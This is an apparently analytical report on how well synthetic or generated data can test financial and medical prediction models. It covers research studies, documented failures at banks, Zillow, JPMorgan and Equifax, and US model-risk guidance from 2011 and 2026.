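van Breugel and colleagues used five datasets, covering income in a US census, Covid-19 patients in Brazil, seriously ill hospital patients, drug use and bank fraud. They compared each estimate with the model's accuracy on a much larger set of held-out records, which they called the oracle. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 points with generated data and 20.3 with the real test set alone. Intervals from five or ten generators also contained the oracle's figure more often than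 bootstrap intervals did, although they were narrower.

The results for racial groups in the census data were uneven. The third column of the table gives the calculated typical error of a direct test if the model's true accuracy were 80%.

| Group's share of the data | People in the real test set | Typical error of a direct test | Error of the generated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | about 1,800 | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
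| 9% | about 190 | 2.3 points | 17.6 points |
| 3% | about 60 | 4.1 points | 3.0 points |
| 1% (two groups) | about 20 each | 7.1 points | 1.1 and 1.0 points |

The generated test did well on the two smallest groups, but for the group with 190 people, testing the model on those people would have been far more accurate. These results come from the best of three kinds of generator. The other two had errors of 16 to 38 points.

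van Breugel and colleagues report that the method offers no improvement when the real test set is large. At the other extreme, with fewer than ten real cases in a group, the intervals became 10 to 20 points wide, and they advise collecting more data.

Their best evidence on distribution shift comes from prostate cancer data. They trained models to predict deaths among American patients, then estimated the models' accuracy on British patients using only the British distributions of a few variables. The estimates were off by an average of 2.3 points, compared with 25.8 for the unadjusted American test data and 18.0 for American records resampled to resemble the British ones. The estimate was poor when they used only one British variable. The researchers had also selected patients so that half of each country's sample had died, which removed any difference in death rates. A lender facing a recession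 could not remove the equivalent difference in default rates, because the default rate is one of the things it needs to predict.

The other shift experiments were easier. The researchers created the "real" shifted populations by resampling real records so that one variable changed and its relationship with all the others stayed the same. They state that the study does not cover changes in the relationship between characteristics and outcomes.

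The bank fraud results provide little evidence about real banking, because the oracle data were synthetic. They came from a public collection that Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) generated with CTGAN for *Turning the Tables*. The experiment therefore tested whether one CTGAN could learn the output of another.

### Fraud and credit data

Jesus and colleagues had access to the real records behind their collection, which were applications to open accounts at a large bank. They trained fraud models on the first six months of real applications and tested them on the last two. With the threshold set to flag 5% of honest applicants, the models caught 75.4% of real fraud. Models trained on the same real applications caught only 44.2% of the fraud in data from the best of 70 generators, and 37.2% in the version with noise added to protect privacy. A bank that relied on the generated test could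 have rejected a good model.

Of the five best generators, the one whose individual variables were closest to the real distributions gave the lowest detection rate, 32.0%, so checking whether the data looked realistic would not have revealed the problem. A more useful sign was that the two variables' correlations with fraud that had been strongest fell by about half, from 0.090 to 0.050 and from 0.089 to 0.037. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) reports that current generators still lose patterns in the timing and speed of transactions and in the links between accounts.

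Generated data did better on credit card defaults. In *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error*, Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on records of Taiwanese cardholders, 22% of whom had defaulted. An ordinary generated test overstated the error of all eight, by five percentage points on average. For logistic regression, it gave an error of 25.5%, when the true error was 21.4%. It still ranked the models well, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the true order. However, the researchers trained the generator on the same records they used to calculate the true error, which a validator could not do.

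In another of their experiments, a neural network predicted whether customers of a Portuguese bank would open a term deposit, with a true error of 10.5%. Its error on the generated test depended heavily on the generator's training data. The error was 11.1% when the generator had learned from the network's own training data, but 46.5% when it had learned only from a small sample.

Hoang Thanh and colleagues' own method, OSYN, corrects for a poor generator by anchoring each generated case to the nearest real one. It gives each generated case a score of

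*ℓ(u) − |ℓ(u) − ℓ(s)|*

where *ℓ* is 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right, *u* is the generated case and *s* is the real one. The score is 1 only if the model is wrong about both. If it is wrong about the generated case alone, the score is 0, so an error that may come from the generator does not count. OSYN keeps the cases with the highest scores and uses them to calculate a lower bound on the model's error.

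The bound was below the true error for all eight credit models. It was close for logistic regression (21.1% against 21.4%) but loose for gradient boosting (13.0% against 17.4%). A validator who wants to approve a model needs an upper bound, which Hoang Thanh and colleagues acknowledge they don't have. They compared OSYN with resampling a real test sample of 500, in which they had raised the share of defaulters to 40%. This made resampling look worse than necessary, since a validator who knew the true default rate could have reweighted the sample.

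Ordinary generated tests do not reliably overstate model error either. On US census data in the same study, they understated it for five of the eight models, by up to 2.7 points.

### Medical images from a different scanner

The most thorough comparison with real shifts comes from medicine. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and to classify breast density in mammograms. They then asked how performance would change if the images came from another scanner or, for X-rays, from patients of the other recorded sex.

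Their generator produces causal counterfactuals. It infers the features specific to a patient's image, then redraws the image as if it came from a different scanner, keeping those features unchanged. The researchers compared the resulting change in performance with the change on real images from that scanner. They did the same for five simple perturbations, such as blurring the image or raising its contrast.

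| What changed | Correlation with the real change, generated images | Correlation, best simple perturbation | Direction correct, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Patient's sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| X-ray scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | lower | 96% |

Generated images also had the smallest average error in nine of the 11 shifts. Simple perturbations usually underestimated the drop in performance. When performance improved on one of the X-ray scanners, the generated images reflected the improvement but the perturbations did not. For mammograms, the generated images underestimated some of the drops, particularly for one scanner.

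The correlation of 0.93 combines nine models moved to a scanner where performance fell with nine moved to one where it rose. Most of it may therefore come from telling the two scanners apart, so it does not show that the method can choose between models. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs, helps to check this. A test that separated the two groups perfectly but ordered the models within each at random would have an average tau of about 0.53, and the reported tau is 0.49. The scanner test therefore seems to have predicted which change would do harm, but not which model it would harm most.

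The researchers trained the generator on images from all the scanners, including the target ones, but did not give it the diagnoses. They limit their conclusion to "specific, represented distribution shifts" and do not claim to predict performance under arbitrary new conditions. They also matched the real test images to the originals by diagnosis, and for X-rays by age, so the comparison leaves out changes in how common the disease is.

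A lender expanding into a new region is in a similar position to a hospital with a new scanner. It has applications from the region before it has any repayment records, and it could train a generator on those applications. It can't do the same for a future recession, because no applications from that period exist yet.

### The cause of a shift

Even with data from the new conditions, a tester needs to know why the data differs from before. Suppose the average income recorded on loan applications falls by a fifth. Applicants may be poorer, which makes them riskier, or a faulty data connection may be replacing some incomes with zero, which doesn't change the applicants' risk. The data could look the same in both cases.

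*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens when a tester assumes the wrong cause for a change in the data. The paper estimates the F1 score of a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of leavers the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. One estimation method, importance weighting, assumes that the mix of customers has changed and gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Another, optimal transport, assumes that the customers are the same but their recorded data have changed.

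| Actual change | Error if the tester assumes no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers use the service less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half of customers' activity is recorded as zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true. When the assumption was false, the method's estimates were less accurate than assuming that performance had not changed. To address this, Leest and colleagues reproduce both changes on older cases with known outcomes, using records of which data connections failed. This generally improved the estimates in experiments with simulated faults.

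This approach suits banks because it can estimate a model's current performance before defaults or fraud reports arrive. But importance weighting assumes that people with the same characteristics behave as they did before, which may not hold in a recession.

### Learning to predict large forecasting errors

Generated data can also help train a warning system, which researchers then score on real errors. In *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024) did this with 49,794 monthly series from three public forecasting competitions. They trained a forecasting model on each competition's series, measured its errors over 12 months, and labelled the worst tenth as large. They then trained a second model to predict large errors from features of each series, such as its trend and irregularity. Because large errors were rare, they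 added artificial examples by interpolating between real ones.

They scored the warnings on the following 12 months. With the better of two ways of adding artificial examples, the second model's AUC was 0.73, 0.71 and 0.79 on the three collections. Without them, it was 0.52, 0.57 and 0.73, only slightly better than chance on the first two.

An AUC of 0.73 is useful but modest. If the warning scores of good and bad forecasts are normally distributed with equal variance, flagging the riskiest tenth of series would catch about 29% of the large errors, compared with 10% for random flags. The warnings generally became less accurate as the researchers raised the threshold for a large error, which is a drawback for anyone concerned with the largest errors. The researchers also did not compare the warnings with a simpler rule, such as flagging the series that the model had forecast worst in the previous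 year.

### A prospective test for a financial model

No published study appears to have recorded the failures that generated scenarios predict for a deployed financial model and then scored those predictions on later outcomes. A lender could run such a trial as follows:

1. **Freeze everything on one date.** The lender stores the credit model, the generator, the plausibility constraints and the failure criterion, so that nobody can adjust them later.
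2. **Divide future loans into segments,** for example by region, product and income. A segment fails if defaults exceed the model's prediction by at least 25% and by more than chance would explain.
3. **Record the predictions.** The lender runs the generated scenarios and lists the segments in which it expects the model to fail.
4. **Record a simple rival's predictions,** such as the segments with the largest errors last year.
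5. **Wait for the outcomes,** which takes at least a year.
6. **Count hits, misses and false alarms.** A hit is a predicted failure that happens, a miss is a failure that nobody predicted, and a false alarm is a predicted failure that does not happen.

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe a lender with 200 segments, 20 of which later fail.

| | Generated scenarios | Last year's errors |
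|---|---|---|
| Segments flagged | 30 | 30 |
| Hits | 12 | 10 |
| Misses | 8 | 10 |
| False alarms | 18 | 20 |
| Correctly not flagged | 162 | 160 |

The generated scenarios caught 60% of the failures, and 40% of their warnings were correct. At that rate, thirty warnings would include twelve correct ones, compared with an average of three if the flags were random, so the scenarios did provide information about which segments would fail. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here because the scenarios classified 87% of segments correctly, while a lender that flagged nothing would have scored 90%.

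The advantage over last year's errors is too small to justify building a generator. Suppose both methods caught the same eight failures, the scenarios alone caught four more, and last year's errors alone caught two more. McNemar's statistic would be (4 − 2)²/6, or about 0.7, which is far from statistically significant. Segments also tend to fail together in a recession, so 20 failures in one year may amount to a single event. The lender would need to repeat the trial from several starting dates.

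Historical data would make it much quicker to test whether generated scenarios predict a model's failures. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, trained a credit model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it, without updates, on each year's loans from 2010 to 2018. Their full dataset has 1.35 million loans. They used no generated scenarios, but a researcher could fit a generator to the loans from before 2010 and score its predictions on the later ones. If the generator is a language model, its training data may cover those later years, so it would have to predict events that haven't happened yet.

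Many scenarios are also conditional. Suppose a scenario predicts that the model will fail in some segment if unemployment rises by three points. If unemployment stays flat, the prediction is neither a hit nor a false alarm. The lender should record the condition and score the prediction only if something close to it occurs. Predictions about severe recessions may go unscored for decades, so a trial would mostly measure how well the scenarios predict failures under ordinary conditions.

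If a lender corrects a model in response to a warning from a synthetic test, and the segment then performs as predicted, nobody can tell whether the warning was right. The lender can avoid this by making decisions with the corrected model while still scoring the same applications with the uncorrected model for comparison.

Rejected applicants are a harder problem because a bank never learns their true outcomes, as Jesus and colleagues point out. If a model turned away good borrowers, the repayment records would not show the error. The lender could check for such errors by approving a small random sample of applicants just below its cut-off, but it would have to accept extra defaults.

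## Recorded failures of deployed financial models

Without a prospective trial, a risk manager can work backwards from past failures by finding a scenario that would have exposed the fault beforehand, then checking whether a generator fitted to the data of the time could have produced it. The answers differ greatly across four well-documented cases because their causes range from a market crash to a faulty software update.

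### Value at risk in March 2020

A large American bank with a correct 99% value-at-risk model should expect less than one breach (a loss above value at risk) in a quarter of 62 trading days. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) found in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash* that nine systemically important banks averaged 6.3 breaches in the first quarter of 2020. The losses came to $6.3 billion under the backtest's assumption that each bank kept its positions unchanged for the day. In practice, the largest banks more than offset these losses with earnings from new trades.

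The breaches also affected capital requirements, because US rules multiply value at risk by a factor that rises from 3, for a bank with up to four breaches in 250 days, to 4, for one with ten or more. Without intervention, the higher factors would have added $3.3 billion to banks' requirements. Regulators first froze the factor and later disregarded every breach between 6 and 27 March, because they blamed unusual markets rather than poor models. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) offered British firms similar relief.

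Abboud and colleagues supported the regulators' view by running simple models, including versions of the GARCH volatility model, on a portfolio split equally between US shares, Treasury bonds and corporate bonds.

| Comparison model | Breaches in the first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, data and parameters updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, current data, parameters from 2019 | 9 |
| Historical simulation, current data | 9 |
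| Historical simulation, data a week old | 9 |
| GARCH, data a week old, parameters from 2019 | 11 |

The banks' average is close to the best of these, although their real portfolios were far more complicated. The comparison may make the banks' models look more accurate than they were. Abboud and colleagues point out that banks have an incentive to overestimate value at risk, which reduces breaches without making the model more accurate.

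Even the best model had six breaches, because a model that learns from past returns can't predict the first days of a crash. The worst model had five more because its data and parameters were old, and generated scenarios could have exposed that weakness. A validator could simulate price paths in which volatility triples within a week, give the model week-old data, and count the breaches. Volatility also jumped in 2008, so a generator fitted to that period could have supplied the paths. The six breaches that even the best model had are less useful to a validator. A scenario that every available model fails gives no reason to switch models, though it may be a reason to hold more capital.

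Abboud and colleagues also suggest that market behaviour itself changed. Apart from a small constant, GARCH forecasts

*tomorrow's variance = α × (today's return)² + β × today's variance*

The estimate of *α* rose from 0.286 on 6 March to 0.394 on 28 March, while *β* rose only from 0.59 to 0.60. If volatility is 1% a day and prices fall by 5%, the earlier values give a forecast of 2.8% for the next day and the later values give 3.2%. A generator built on the earlier values would have simulated slightly too little volatility on the days after each fall. But the *α* estimates have standard errors of 0.07 and 0.11, so the increase could be due to chance.

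A generator fitted to a long enough market history could have produced falls this large. The S&P 500 lost 12% on its worst day of the quarter, twice the loss on a one-in-100 day in 2007 to 2009, but it had lost about 20% on a single day in October 1987. A generator fitted only to the calmer decade before the pandemic would have had to extrapolate, and the generators trained before a crisis and tested through it did this badly.

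### Bank machine-learning models in the pandemic

The evidence on credit and fraud models is much thinner. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed banks on their use of machine learning, and about 35% reported that the pandemic had harmed their models' performance (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020, *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*). Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits* gives the number of banks as 32, so about 11 reported harm. The survey distinguished small effects from large ones but did not measure their size, and Bholat and colleagues say more research is needed on how much the affected models mattered to the banks.

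They think the likely causes were sharp economic changes such as rising unemployment and mortgage forbearance, in which lenders let borrowers pause or reduce payments. Unemployment mainly changes a model's inputs, and a generator can easily produce more applicants without jobs. Forbearance changes how often borrowers with the same inputs default. Suppose 10% of borrowers who lose their jobs normally default within a year. For 1,000 newly unemployed borrowers, a generator fitted to past loans would produce about 100 defaults, and a credit model fitted to the same loans would predict about 100, so the model would pass the test. If forbearance then prevented 80 of those defaults that year, the model would have predicted five times the actual number.

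The scenario could have exposed this only if somebody had added the payment holiday to it. A risk manager or a language model could have proposed one, but it would not have followed from the historical link between unemployment and default. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models used by UK banks?* concludes that such changes call for more continuous monitoring and validation than static tests provide.

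### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It planned to resell them quickly at close to the price it paid, which required forecasting prices three to six months ahead. On an earnings call in November 2021, chief executive Rich Barton said the company had tested this plan with historical data and simulations (Zillow Group, 2021). Zillow aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold. It gained 5.76% in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose 5% to 7% in the fourth. Barton said its price forecasts had been wrong in both directions "by much more than we modeled as possible".

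In a press release the same day, Zillow Group (2021) reported a $304 million write-down on homes it had overpaid for and predicted another $240 million to $265 million in losses. It also announced that it would close the service and cut about a quarter of its workforce. On the call, it told investors to expect a further $175 million to $230 million in closure costs, for a total of $719 million to $799 million.

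Zillow's forecasting error became so expensive because the company was buying homes so fast. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Its revenue from those sales implies an average price of about $387,000, so the write-down was roughly 8% of the price of each home it bought that quarter. The 6,648 homes added to its stock would be worth about $2.6 billion at that price, so each percentage point of error on them cost about $26 million. Zillow also admitted that it had overestimated how quickly it could expand its operations. A shortage of renovation workers delayed resales, which left it exposed to price changes for longer.

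A pricing model can perform worse in use than in testing because sellers choose which offers to accept. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer sold to it. In a hypothetical example, Zillow makes offers on 200 homes, with forecasts 5% too high for half and 5% too low for the other half, so the average error is zero. If 15 owners accept the high offers and only five accept the low ones, Zillow overpays by an average of 2.5% on the 20 homes it buys. The model would look unbiased in a test on all 200 homes, but its average error on the purchased homes would exceed a two-point target. Zillow's disclosures do not show how much of its actual loss arose this way.

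Zillow needed a scenario in which price growth fell short of the forecast just as purchases surged and renovations fell behind. A generator fitted to house prices since 2000 could have produced the price path, because the data included the much worse fall after 2006. It could not have produced the surge in purchases or the renovation delays. Zillow's quarterly revenue from selling homes was more than six times that of a year earlier, so it had little data on operating at that scale. But a risk manager could have calculated the loss on a spreadsheet by assuming a 5% overestimate, 10,000 homes and a delay of three months.

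Zillow's profitable second quarter was a simpler warning, though firms seldom investigate a model because its profits are too high. The gain was nearly three times the limit Zillow had set, so a failure criterion that counted errors in both directions would have rejected the forecasts before the losses arrived.

Barton's account is obviously biased, since unpredictable prices are a more comfortable explanation than reckless buying. He did reject one excuse, saying that Zillow could have blamed extraordinary events and adjusted its models, but that it would be naive to assume such events would not recur.

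### JPMorgan's value-at-risk spreadsheet

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on a large position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies will default. The bank's chief investment office, which held the position, exceeded its value-at-risk limit in January. At the end of that month the bank adopted a new model that roughly halved the office's reported value at risk, ending the breach.

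The new model ran on spreadsheets. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013), drawing on the bank's own investigation, reported that an error in one formula lowered value at risk. The formula calculated the relative change in a hazard rate (an estimate of how likely a company is to default in a given period). It should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct relative change is 0.2/2.1, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet gave 0.2/4.2, or 4.8%. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the error halved every change and made these rates look half as volatile as they were.

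An invariance test would have missed this error. A tester might reasonably require value at risk to roughly double when all the price moves double, but a formula that halves everything would still pass. Catching the error requires a case with a known answer, such as the rise from 2.0% to 2.2%. Data from any ordinary day can provide one, so no scenario generator is needed.

Backtesting should also have caught the error fairly quickly if it halved value at risk as a whole. With Gaussian returns, losses exceed half of the correct 95% value at risk on about 21% of days, instead of 5%. Over 20 trading days, that means about four breaches instead of one, enough for the Kupiec test to reject the model. The actual effect was probably less clear because the formula affected only some of the inputs.

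Testing JPMorgan's model on thousands of generated scenarios would have been impractical. The bank's own model reviewers had noted that staff ran the calculation by hand, and called it "error prone" and "not easily scalable", according to ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013). Staff also copied and pasted data into the spreadsheets without enough quality control. A validator could have rewritten the model as a program and tested the program, but it would probably have used the correct formula, so the tests would have missed the error in the spreadsheet.

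No one can say how much of the $6 billion loss a correct spreadsheet would have prevented, since traders chose the position and managers allowed it to grow. The bank blamed the spreadsheet for only part of the problem. A correct formula also would not have settled whether a unit in breach of its risk limit should be able to end the breach by changing how it measures risk. A rule could require the old and new models to run side by side for some months, with the old limit in force until someone outside the unit explains the difference between their results.

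### Equifax's frozen date

The Equifax case shows how a sound model can give wrong results when the system around it supplies wrong inputs. Equifax, one of the main US credit reporting agencies, calculates facts about each consumer's borrowing, which scoring models use to produce credit scores for lenders. According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement with Equifax, a server began using a fixed date instead of the current one after a code change on 17 March 2022. This affected date-based facts for certain models, such as whether a consumer had ever been 60 days late on a credit card. The error lasted until 8 April. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

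To see how a fixed date could lower a score, take a consumer whose last late payment was in March 2020 and a model that penalises late payments in the past 24 months. In April 2022 that payment was 25 months old and should no longer have counted. If the server had used January 2021 as the current date, the payment would have looked ten months old and the consumer would have lost points. (The order does not give the date that the server actually used.)

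According to Equifax's own analysis, more than 600,000 consumers received scores at least ten points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low. On an example scale from Hashemi and Fathi, where every 15 points doubles the odds of repayment, a 25-point drop from 600 raises the implied probability of default from 4.8% to 13.7%. Equifax sold scores on several scales, so the effect on a real application would differ.

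Equifax paid a $15 million penalty for both this error and its handling of consumers' disputes, according to the CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. State settlements are a better guide to the penalty for the error alone. Pennsylvania fined the company $470,000 over about 51,000 residents with lower scores, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports* (2024). New York settled for $725,000 over 76,000 residents, as the law firm Orrick reported in *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025). Both amounts come to between $9 and $10 a person. A borrower who paid a higher interest rate because of the error could easily have lost more.

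A tester could have exposed the fault by submitting the same credit file twice, changing only the server's clock to a year later the second time, and checking that the age of each late payment increased by a year. This is a metamorphic test in which the output should change, and it needs no scenario generator or repayment records.

The point in the system where the test ran would have mattered more than the number of scenarios. A learned generator would probably have fed facts such as a late payment ten months ago straight to the scoring model, bypassing the faulty server. A clean result from before 17 March would also have been no use after that date. Equifax could have scored a sample of consumers with the old and new code before release and investigated any difference. It did analyse score changes, but the order cites that analysis only as a measure of the harm.

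The order describes a related coding mistake from the same month, which duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 consumers' files. Equifax fixed the code in April but was still removing duplicates in November, and while doing so found another 10,000 duplicates that its systems had created since January 2020. No test of a scoring model would have caught the mistake. A scenario can't show that a debt appears twice by mistake, because some people have two similar debts. That requires checking the file against the lender's records.

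### Failures that altered inputs could reveal

The table matches each failure with inputs that would have exposed it and with a more direct safeguard.

| Failure | Revealing inputs | Could a generator fitted to the data of the time supply them? | More direct safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk calculated from old data | Volatility triples within a week | Yes, from 2008 | Faster data updates |
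| Bank credit models in 2020 | Job losses combined with payment holidays | Only the job losses | Monitoring of outcomes |
| Zillow's purchases | Prices fall short of forecasts while purchases surge and renovations stall | Only the prices | A limit on homes held |
| JPMorgan's formula | Any market day with a known answer | Yes, but unnecessary | Code review |
| JPMorgan's escape from its limit | None | No | Independent approval |
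| Equifax's frozen date | The same file on a later date | Yes, but unnecessary | Comparison of old and new code |
| Equifax's duplicate debts | None | No | Checks against lenders' records |

A realistic generator had a clear advantage only for the first failure. The formula and date errors would have shown up on almost any input, as long as the tester used the live system and knew the correct answer. For Zillow and the bank credit models, the scenarios lacked a fact about the business or government policy that better modelling of past prices or loans would not have supplied.

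More scenarios might not have changed what the firms did either. JPMorgan's reviewers had already criticised the spreadsheets, and Zillow's second-quarter result was well outside its target. A generated test would have added another warning, but someone with the authority to stop trading or buying would still have had to act on it.

### How hindsight affects the choice of scenario

All of these revealing inputs come from people who know what went wrong. The Federal Reserve's severely adverse scenario for the 2020 stress tests allows one useful check without hindsight, because the Fed published it on 6 February, shortly before the pandemic hit markets. Abboud and colleagues compared it with the largest market moves that followed.

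| Measure | Federal Reserve scenario | Largest move, first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 share index | −26% | −34% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −0.60 points | −1.34 points |
| Extra yield on five-year municipal bonds | +0.28 points | +2.15 points |
| US oil price | −32% | −67% |
| Gold price | +11% | −12.5% |
| Cost of insuring investment-grade company debt | +433% | +247% |
| Commercial mortgage securities | −44% | −12% |

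Of the 18 measures in the full comparison, 12 moved further than in the scenario. This somewhat overstates the shortfall, because the last column uses the worst pair of days in the quarter. Between 6 and 27 March, seven of the 18 moved further than in the scenario. The scenario's errors on particular assets are more telling than these counts. It was far too severe for commercial mortgages, far too mild for municipal bonds, and wrong about the direction of gold. An investor who held gold as protection against a fall in shares would have looked safer in the scenario than in the crash.

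Experts wrote that scenario for a stress test, not to predict the next crisis, so it doesn't show how well an automatic generator would have done. A researcher could test this by fitting a generator to data up to 6 February 2020 and counting how many of its scenarios resemble the events of March 2020. The researcher would need to fix the generator's settings and the definition of "resemble" in advance.

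Even if a generated scenario matched a later failure, the match would be weak evidence that the generator could have caught it. If a generator had produced 10,000 scenarios in February 2020 and five resembled the following month, nobody at the time could have picked out those five. Enough randomly generated scenarios would eventually include a crash too. A fairer test is whether the scenario would have been among the few that a risk committee examined and acted on. That test must also count false alarms, which accounts of a single failure leave out.

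### Failures that never become public

Published failures are a selected sample. These four came to light through supervisors' data, a listed company's duty to inform investors, a loss too large to hide and government enforcement. A credit model that turns away good borrowers would not come to light in any of these ways. The cases also cannot be used to estimate how common each cause is, because they were chosen to be different.

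Records of public failures can make testing look useless because they omit the faults that firms found and fixed privately. Suppose that 40 models in use each have a serious fault. Generated scenarios reveal 30 of the faults, which the firms correct privately, and the other ten models fail in public. Someone who studied only the public failures would find that testing had missed every one, although it had caught three-quarters of the faults.

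The bias can also favor scenario testing. Outsiders often can't tell whether a firm ran scenarios before a failure, so they may assume that it didn't and that testing would have helped. Zillow did run simulations, but outsiders know this only because Barton mentioned them while explaining why they had been wrong.

Banks could fill part of the gap by keeping a dated log of every fault that a generated scenario reveals, the correction that followed and the failures that occurred anyway. They have little reason to publish it, since doing so would expose faults that customers and regulators never noticed. A supervisor could collect the logs in confidence and publish only the totals.

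## Supervisory guidance and surveys of practice

Supervisors can influence how banks test their models before anything fails, through written guidance and examiners' questions. In guidance that stood for 15 years, US supervisors told banks to try extreme inputs and unusual scenarios, but the guidance that replaced it in April 2026 mentions neither.

### Extreme inputs in the 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, applied to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, with allowance for size and complexity. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011), which supervises national banks, issued the same text. The agencies wanted developers to test models under "scenarios that are outside the range of ordinary expectations" and to try extreme inputs to find where they stop working.

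They also recommended sensitivity analysis, in which a validator makes small changes to a model's inputs and checks that the output stays within an expected range. In the one-variable credit model from the loan experiments, raising an applicant's debt-to-income ratio from 0.10 to 0.11 raises the predicted probability of default from 15.4% to 15.8%. A validator who expected a rise of at most one percentage point would pass the model. The expected range is the failure criterion in this test, and someone has to justify it.

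According to the OCC, varying several inputs at once can reveal unexpected interactions. If a model has 20 inputs and each can take five values, changing one input at a time for a single applicant takes 80 runs. Changing every pair takes another 3,040, and trying every combination takes about 95 trillion. A search program like Hashemi and Fathi's is one way to automate the choice of which combinations to try.

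The agencies expected management to plan how to use the results, such as by changing the model, relying on it less or limiting its use. They also wanted banks to watch for conditions in which a model was known to work badly. A generated scenario can help with this even if nobody knows how likely it is. For example, if generated scenarios show that a credit model is inaccurate whenever unemployment is above 8%, the bank can tighten its controls as unemployment approaches that level.

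### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2), which replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | All supervised banking organisations, in proportion to size and complexity | Those with more than $30 billion in assets |
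| Back-testing | Named | Named |
| Sensitivity analysis and extreme inputs | Named | Not named |
| Scenarios outside ordinary expectations | Named | Not named |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Spreadsheets | Described as particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in them excluded |
| Generative and agentic AI | No separate treatment | Excluded |

The 2026 text does not mention generated scenarios or stress tests of models either. The tests it names include out-of-sample testing (on cases developers did not use to build the model), out-of-time testing (on a different period), back-testing and outlier analysis. The Federal Reserve presents these as examples, so a bank can still use generated scenarios.

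Most of the named tests compare a model with real outcomes, so they can only cover conditions that have occurred. According to the 2011 text, data available in good times may not reflect stressed conditions, and loss estimates can become too optimistic. A bank that runs only the tests named in 2026 could miss this problem.

Separate US guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Stress Testing for Banking Organizations*, covers tests of how stressful events would affect a whole bank's financial condition. These tests rely on the bank's loss models, so an error in one of those models can produce a falsely reassuring result.

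The agencies also state that the new guidance contains no enforceable standards and that ignoring it will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is narrower, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. However, the OCC and FDIC have told examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. A bank is therefore unlikely to be criticized just for having no scenario tests.

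The text may have more influence than the label "guidance" suggests. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, classified SR 11-7 as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. It also predicts that examiners will keep asking how banks test generative AI, even though the 2026 guidance excludes it.

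The new definition of a model excludes some software of the kind that has caused recorded failures. It covers complex quantitative methods based on statistical, economic or financial theory, but not simple arithmetic or rule-based software that isn't based on such theory. Software like that on the Equifax server, which calculated how long ago a consumer had paid late, would therefore be excluded. JPMorgan's value-at-risk model would be covered because it applied financial theory, even though the error was in a spreadsheet formula. The 2011 guidance addressed both kinds of fault more directly by recommending checks on data inputs, control of code changes and special attention to spreadsheets.

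### The OCC's framework for "Super Intelligence"

The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it does not cover language models that approve loans or choose trades. For tools outside its scope, it says only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin dated 4 November, partly fills this gap with a framework for examiners.

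Following an executive order, the OCC uses "Super Intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence, together with the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The framework's name is misleading because it suggests machines that far surpass human intelligence. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the rest.

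It has 16 components, ranging from permitted use and data governance to testing and internal audit. The central principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. The OCC gives the example of a simple rule-based program with authority to start payments, which can be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, a language model that rejects applicants without human review needs a more thorough audit than one that summarises applications for a loan officer.

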